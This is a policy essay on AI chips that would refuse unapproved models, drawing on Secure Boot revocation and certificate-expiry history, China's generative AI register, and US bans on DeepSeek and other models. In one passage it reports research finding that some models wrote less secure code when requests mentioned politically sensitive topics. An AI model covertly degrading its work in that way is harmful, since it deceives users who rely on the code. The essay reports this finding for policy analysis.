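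In August 2024, Microsoft automatically sent an SBAT update to Windows PCs. It meant to skip those that also had Linux, but failed to recognise some of them. Several distributions had not yet published a GRUB with a high enough generation number, so shim refused to start Linux on those PCs. mjg59 blames both Microsoft and the distributions. auscitte's *Inner Workings of UEFI Secure Boot Signature Revocation List (DBX) Updates* describes an earlier case, in which an Ubuntu disc no longer started because dbx contained its boot loader's hash.

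Microsoft's caution therefore seems reasonable. A bootkit like BlackLotus threatens only PCs that an attacker already controls, while a faulty revocation can stop a PC that nobody has attacked from starting. If a compulsory revocation reached a billion PCs and had this effect on one in a thousand, a million PCs wouldn't start. But Microsoft's caution has also left attackers with a usable, validly signed file for years.

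Revocation ought to be easier on AI chips than on PCs. NVIDIA makes both its GPUs and their firmware, and it sells far fewer types of data centre GPU than there are types of PC, so it could test an update on nearly all of them. Also, a GPU that refuses one model can still run others. But an authority would find it hard to revoke a popular model before a substitute was ready.

### What happened when the certificates expired

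Microsoft's 2011 certificates expired in 2026. The one that authorises changes to db and dbx expired on 24 June, the one for other companies' boot software on 27 June, and the one for Windows on 19 October. Microsoft had issued replacements in 2023, but distributed them cautiously for most of two years. According to Windows Latest's *Microsoft released the Windows 11 Secure Boot update for all PCs* (2026), Microsoft extended automatic updates to the vast majority of supported home PCs only in June.

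PCs that missed the update kept working. Pixel Magazine's *Certificados do Secure Boot expiram hoje, vê já o teu Windows* (2026), published the day the last certificate expired, said that most PCs would start as before. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) says that PCs without the update still get ordinary Windows updates but no longer receive additions to dbx or fixes for the boot manager.

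ESET explains that Secure Boot ignores a certificate's expiry date when it checks a signature. The expiry of the 2011 certificates therefore did not revoke any file signed with them, and each file remains valid until an entry in dbx blocks it.

A PC without the new certificates has two outdated lists. Its dbx can let it run dangerous boot loaders that researchers have found since the list's last update, while its db stops it from running software signed only with the 2023 certificates. Such software will increasingly include Linux. Fedora Magazine's *Expiration of Microsoft Secure Boot keys* says that new versions of shim will carry only the 2023 signature once the old certificate has expired.

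Some new PCs have the reverse problem, accepting only the 2023 certificates and refusing older software. Debian says this has already caused trouble for some users. It also criticises Microsoft for the short notice. Microsoft created the new keys in 2023 but did not sign other organisations' software with them until October 2025, about eight months before the old certificate expired. A common rule of thumb is to start replacing a certificate halfway through its life, which in this case would have been around 2018 or 2019. Debian and Red Hat have responded with versions of shim that carry both signatures. Red Hat's *Secure Boot Certificate Changes in 2026* says the company's version will start on any machine with either certificate.

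Nobody seems to have published a count of the PCs that missed the update. Pureinfotech's *Microsoft explains the security risks of Secure Boot certificates expiring in 2026* says that Windows 10 PCs without extended support will not get the new certificates. Windows 10 still ran on 16.9% of Windows PCs in July (Hale, 2026, *Windows 10 still powers 1 in 6 PCs*), but some of those had extended support. Other PCs need new firmware first, and Microsoft (2026) warns that the manufacturer may no longer provide it.

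An AI authority could make its approvals actually expire, as Petrie's licences do, so that a chip that missed an update would stop running previously approved models. This would close the gap that outdated PCs leave open, but a hospital whose GPU missed a renewal would lose a harmless model. Secure Boot avoids that problem, but its old approvals last as long as the machine does.

### Linux and the signatures that everyone forgot

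Linux distributions often publish new boot loaders and kernels, and having Microsoft sign each one would be slow. Instead, Microsoft signs a distribution's copy of shim once, and that copy contains the distribution's own certificate. The PC's firmware checks shim, shim checks GRUB against the distribution's certificate, and GRUB then checks the kernel. This lets the distribution sign updates itself without asking Microsoft again.

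This works well for most Linux users. Someone who installs Debian or Fedora on a PC usually has nothing to configure. It is harder for small projects, which need Microsoft to sign their shim, and for people who build their own kernels, which no distribution has signed.

Letting large companies sign their own derivatives of approved AI models would work much like shim, and Secure Boot's history suggests a long-term risk. In February 2026, ESET reported 11 old shims, all signed by Microsoft, that could be used to bypass Secure Boot on most PCs. They came from Linux distributions, diagnostic tools and the software that Finland uses for its school-leaving exams. Some accepted close to a hundred other programs, many of which were old and probably flawed. An attacker could use one of these shims on any PC that accepted Microsoft's certificate for other companies' software, even if the PC's owner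 had never used the product that the shim came from.

SBAT did not help, because these shims were older than SBAT and did not check its version numbers. Microsoft had to add their hashes to dbx, which it did on 9 June, 113 days after the report and three weeks later than planned. One of the flaws had been fixed in newer versions of shim for almost ten years.

Nobody can reliably say how many similar shims remain, because there is no complete record of those Microsoft signed before volunteers began reviewing new ones in public in 2017. An authority that let companies sign their own models would need to publish every approval from the first day, including every key it had allowed others to use. Otherwise it could be unable to revoke an approval because nobody remembered giving it.

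### Who may override the lists

On most PCs the owner can override both lists, legally and for free, by turning Secure Boot off in the firmware settings. Many PCs also let the owner add their own key to db, and shim keeps another list of keys the owner has added, called Machine Owner Keys. Someone who writes an operating system or studies bootkits can therefore sign their own code and run it with Secure Boot on, without anyone's permission. Doing this takes some skill and perhaps an hour.

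Owners have never had this freedom on every device. Microsoft required makers of ordinary Windows 8 PCs to let owners turn Secure Boot off, but prohibited this on tablets with Windows RT, a version of Windows for Arm chips. Starting with Windows 10, makers of ordinary PCs could leave the option out. Some also leave out the menu for adding keys. On PCs that meet Microsoft's stricter "Secured-core" standard, the certificate for other companies' software should be off by default, so the owner has to change a setting before most versions of Linux will start.

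Secure Boot protects the owner from other people, so the owner's ability to override it doesn't undermine it. Changing shim's key lists requires physical access to the PC, which malware arriving over the internet doesn't have. This requirement is a simple way to distinguish the owner from such malware, but an imperfect safeguard, because a thief or a hotel cleaner may also have physical access.

A model list would be meant to restrict the chip's owner, who nearly always has physical access to the chip or employs someone who does. If AI chips had the same setting, a university laboratory could use it to study an altered copy of GLM-5.3, but someone planning to attack a bank could just as easily use it to run the same copy. No change to the menu would prevent this, because the firmware can detect that someone is at the machine but not what they intend to do with the model.

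Removing the override would leave researchers dependent on the authority. Judging by the PlayStation 3, it would also give skilled owners a reason to attack the list. As a compromise, a chip could let its owner turn the list off but report this through attestation, though that would restrain only owners who need something from whoever requests the attestation.

The authority could instead sign an override that works only on particular chips and expires after a set time, such as 90 days. A laboratory would then have to apply and wait, which Secure Boot researchers don't have to do on an ordinary PC.

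## Government lists of approved and banned AI

Microsoft decides which programs may start most PCs, but a list of AI models would probably need government backing, since it would restrict what people do with chips they own. Governments already approve and ban some AI. China keeps a register of approved services, and the United States has several rules and proposals aimed at Chinese AI. Neither country designed its lists for use in chips, and few of the entries identify a specific file for firmware to refuse.

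### China's register of approved services

China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public. A provider has to file with the local internet regulator if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). This covers nearly every public chatbot. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe two filings, one for the algorithm with the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and one for the service with the CAC's provincial office. A company that uses a model only internally doesn't have to file.

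Most of the testing follows a document called TC260-003, which China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024. A national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, the procedure goes roughly like this:

1. The provider writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from calls to overthrow the state to discrimination and breaches of privacy.
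2. It puts at least 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
3. It asks at least 300 questions that the model ought to refuse, and the model must refuse 95% of them. It also asks at least 300 that the model ought to answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those.
4. It sends the results to the regulator with its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. The regulator then runs tests of its own.

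The limit on unnecessary refusals is sensible, and an authority elsewhere could copy it. But the tests mostly measure a service's output to ordinary users while its filters are on. A keyword filter is separate from the weights, so anyone with the weights could run them without it. The tests were also designed to check content, so a model could pass them all and still be good at building exploits.

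The procedure has become faster. Beijing's city government said in February that filing there now took two months on average, after it began giving companies one-to-one guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). China's list of filed services grew by 446 in 2025, to 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026 the total was 1,245, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The number of new services rose from 48 in January and February to 133 in September and October.

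Apps that call a filed model directly go through a lighter procedure, registration with a local office, which 955 had completed by the end of October. This is a little like letting companies build on an approved model without a full review. It works because the app's maker doesn't change the weights, so it would be a poor precedent for models that companies retrain.

Three of the services filed in September and October run on phones. They are the register's closest equivalent to a chip's allowlist, but the filing system doesn't make the phone check for approval. Instead, providers must show users the model's name and its filing or registration number, and the authorities act against those who break the rules. In the first stage of a 2026 campaign, the authorities dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly bulletin.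 That is over six times the number of services and apps that had passed by October. Some of those products may have broken other rules, but the figure suggests that a great deal of AI stays outside the register, even in a country that controls its internet closely.

### What reviewing every model would take

China's register grew by about 2.2 services a day in September and October. Hugging Face passed one million models in September 2024 and two million about eleven months later, so people were uploading roughly 3,000 models a day, and that rate has probably risen since. At its recent pace, China's register would take almost four years to add one day's uploads.

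Apple reviews about 25,000 apps a day, so volume alone doesn't make review impossible. The number of reviewers needed also depends on how long each review takes. If people submit *u* models a day and one reviewer needs *w* working days for each, an authority whose staff work 220 days a year needs about *u* × *w* × 365/220 reviewers. If the procedure takes 60 days, as in Beijing, about 60*u* models are in the queue at any time.

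The table assumes ten working days per model. That figure is invented, as are the 1% and the 100 originals a year. The 40 compressed copies per model match the count for GLM-5.3.

| What the authority reviews | Models a day | Reviewers needed | Models in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every upload | 3,000 | About 50,000 | 180,000 |
| The largest 1% of uploads | 30 | About 500 | 1,800 |
| 100 large originals a year, with 40 compressed copies of each | 11 | About 190 | 670 |
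| 100 large originals a year | 0.3 | About 5 | 16 |

Reviewing every upload looks infeasible. Many uploads are duplicates or abandoned experiments, so the authority could review a model only when somebody asks to run it, but a student who trains a small model usually wants to run it the same day.

Reviewing only large original models looks quite manageable, although five reviewers is surely too few. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 came 23 days after the model's release. If a review like that occupied 20 people for 16 working days, 100 reviews a year would need about 145 staff. A government could easily afford them, but would have difficulty finding people with the skills, since AI companies want to hire them too.

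If publishers recorded how they made their compressed copies, the authority could approve those copies without testing them. The difference between the table's last two rows is the work this would save. Fine-tuned copies would be harder to approve this way, because further training can add an ability that the original lacked.

### American bans and what they name

The clearest American ban is on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. In an order dated 24 July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) told federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove them from their systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". It does not cover national security systems, but a December 2025 law had already targeted DeepSeek's use in intelligence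 agencies' systems.

States had moved earlier. In February 2025, Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) described executive action in Texas, New York and Virginia. Bills in Georgia and Kansas would have kept DeepSeek and other Chinese models off state-issued devices. The proposed federal No Adversarial AI Act would bar government systems from using any model from a foreign adversary, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). Congress had not passed the bill by October.

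The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports to the foreign companies it names. American suppliers need a licence to send them goods, software or technology covered by US export rules, but the list does not restrict what the companies publish. Zhipu was already on the list when it released GLM-5.3, and Americans could still download the model. Adding more Chinese developers to the list might make it harder for them to train their next models, but it would not remove existing copies of the models they have already released.

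Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the administration could sanction Chinese companies found to have copied American models through distillation. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (Reuters, 2026) reports that officials had not punished any by mid-November. The same article describes a milder plan, under which companies such as Airbnb would have to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. The plan's supporters hope to discourage such use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the plan was gaining support.

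Besides disclosure, the House committees whose report criticised Airbnb recommend keeping Chinese models out of the riskiest parts of critical infrastructure, and out of federal systems and contracts except under limited waivers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). One group of their 12 recommendations is headed "Know What Is Running". The report calls for a standard for recording where models come from, as well as the bill of materials.

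| Measure | What it names | Status |
|---|---|---|
| China's register | Services, by name and provider | In force |
| DHS order | DeepSeek, its affiliates and products built on its models | In force |
| Entity List | Companies, including Zhipu | In force, for exports to them |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Foreign adversaries' models | Not passed by October 2026 |
| Disclosure plan | Chinese models | Under discussion in November 2026 |
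| House committees' proposed bans | Chinese models | Recommended |
| Commerce Department order of 12 June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Ended in practice on 1 July |

Only the June order, which concerned an American company, singled out particular models, and it identified them by name. None of these measures includes a file hash, which a chip would need.

### From a company's name to a list of files

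An authority could turn a ban on a company into a denylist by collecting everything the company has published. For DeepSeek's original releases, that might take a clerk a few days. The clause about other companies' products is much harder to enforce because it requires knowing what those products contain.

Often nobody outside a company knows which model its product is built on. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), this became public only because an independent developer recognised the underlying model. The government has had trouble with its own systems too. Reuters reported in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

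A ban on a country's models also needs a rule for models with origins in more than one country. Composer 2 is an American product built on a Chinese base model. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a version of Meta's American model Llama that it had trained on the outputs of its own model. Either could arguably be called Chinese or American, but firmware must classify a model before loading it. A list of hashes would at least force the authority to decide each case openly.

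If the bill of materials recorded hashes as well as names, a company would know which of its products a new denylist entry affected before the chips began blocking them. DoorDash told the House committees that it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. It said it could replace most of them almost immediately, but replacing one that was embedded in a larger system might take up to six months. Without an inventory, a company might not discover such a dependence until the system stopped.

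A chip is also probably the wrong place to enforce the DeepSeek ban. Most of the risks that DHS cites concern DeepSeek's own apps and servers. The apps collect personal data, the servers are in China, and Chinese law gives the authorities wide access to private companies' systems. A copy of the weights on an American server need not send anything to China. According to IANS, the House committees accept that running models in the United States substantially reduces this risk. DHS also warns that the models themselves may contain malware or other weaknesses, which would be a concern wherever the weights ran. Blocking an app or a web address would deal with the other risks with far less effort.

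### The order of 12 June

The June order shows how quickly a government can withdraw a model when one company controls it. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The models came back on 1 July, 19 days later.

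The order was about foreigners, but Americans also lost access to the models. Anthropic lost sales, and its customers, who had done nothing wrong and had no part in the decision, had to switch to alternatives without notice. A company that had tuned its work to Fable 5 might have needed most of the 19 days to test a replacement.

Enforcement by chip would lead to the same kind of mistake, because firmware has even less information about its users than Anthropic has and cannot detect whether the person sending a question is American. An authority that wanted to keep a model from foreigners could only approve it for particular chips, and an American company's chips also serve foreign staff and customers.

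Withdrawing an approval from chips would be slower than switching off a hosted model, because a chip's owner can put off an update. Anthropic ran its models on machines that it or its partners controlled. Approvals that expired weekly, like Petrie's licences, would solve this, but they would also let an official stop a hospital's model within days, by mistake or under political pressure. The hospital could not then turn to another supplier for the same model file.

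Khawam argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints. If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, the June order could have stopped Anthropic from distributing it further but would have left existing copies running. A chip with a model list would be one chokepoint, at least for owners who had installed the list and kept it up to date.

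### Banning by origin or by ability

The case for restricting Chinese open-weight models combines two arguments that would produce quite different lists.

One concern is dependence. The House committees compare Chinese models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading site over the past year, according to the committees' report, and the best American open-weight model ranked tenth in a recent comparison, behind six Chinese ones. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Smalley that companies will always ignore security to cut costs.

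The other argument is about what the models can do, especially GLM-5.3's ability to build exploits. This would justify banning a model with that ability regardless of which country it came from. A list based on capability would include an American open-weight model as capable as GLM-5.3 and leave out the Qwen model that answers Airbnb's guests. A list based on dependence would include the Qwen model and leave out the American one.

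Dangerous abilities are a better reason than dependence to block a model in a chip, because a dangerous model is dangerous on any machine, while a government can reduce dependence by other means. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that Congress advanced a bill in September to promote American open-weight models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Such competition would give companies a reason to switch without shutting down the systems they already have, but it would not stop someone from using GLM-5.3 for an attack.

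Companies that use Chinese models reply that they have limited the risk themselves. Airbnb told Reuters that it relies overwhelmingly on American models and runs its few Chinese ones only through approved providers in the United States. Using American providers addresses the worry about data better than the worry about hidden behaviour. The House report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics, and this could also happen on an American server. That finding is a reason to test the code or to keep such a model out of a power station, but it hardly justifies stopping a private company's chips from running the model to summarise support calls.

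*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a middle course, in which a careful risk assessment determines how openly a developer may release a model. It also finds that no common standard exists for that decision. An authority that started a model list now would therefore have to write the standard as well as apply it, and its first few refusals would probably be controversial.

### Who could appeal

People affected by existing lists have few ways to object. China's regulator announces how many services have passed, but its notice for September and October doesn't include the number refused, so outsiders cannot tell how often applicants fail or why. Apple, a private company, publishes more about its rejections than the regulator does.

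In the United States, the law behind the DeepSeek order gives a named company 30 days to respond to a recommendation against it and 60 days after an order to ask a federal appeals court for review. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) calls this recourse limited. Agencies had 60 days from the order to request exceptions. Counting from 24 July, that period ended on 22 September, four weeks before DHS published the order. A contractor with a product built on DeepSeek's models might have learned of the ban after that deadline, unless an agency had told it earlier.

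Export controls offer less recourse. A company on the Entity List can ask a committee of officials from several departments to remove it, but the committee needs a unanimous vote to remove a company and only a majority to add one. The 2018 law on export controls also exempts decisions like the June order from most of the usual court review of government agencies. The rules can also be hard to obtain. According to Bot Mutiny, the White House has withheld all 30 records that a lawsuit sought about its framework for reviewing AI models before release, including a seven-page document that sets out the framework.

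These procedures let the listed company object, but with open-weight models, someone else often has more reason to. Zhipu might not bother to contest an American listing, and the maker of a popular compressed copy may be anonymous. A start-up or university group that runs the model could lose the most, yet it would have no standing under rules written for suppliers. The rules for a model list would need to let anyone who runs a model challenge its listing or ask for its approval.

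A government list would also need a rule for pending appeals. Under an allowlist, the model stays blocked during the appeal, so an authority can effectively refuse it by delaying the decision. A deadline would help, perhaps with automatic approval for smaller models if the authority missed it. Automatic approval would be reckless for the largest models, so their applicants would need a court that could order a decision.

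Under a denylist, the authority has to make its case against a model before the chip refuses to run it. If the model is published, its developer or a university could repeat the authority's tests and show that the authority was wrong. That becomes difficult when the evidence is secret. The House committees' report has a classified annex, and a test that proves a model can attack a bank may be too dangerous to publish. A judge or an independent panel with security clearance could examine such evidence, but a hobbyist whose model had stopped working would have to trust the result.
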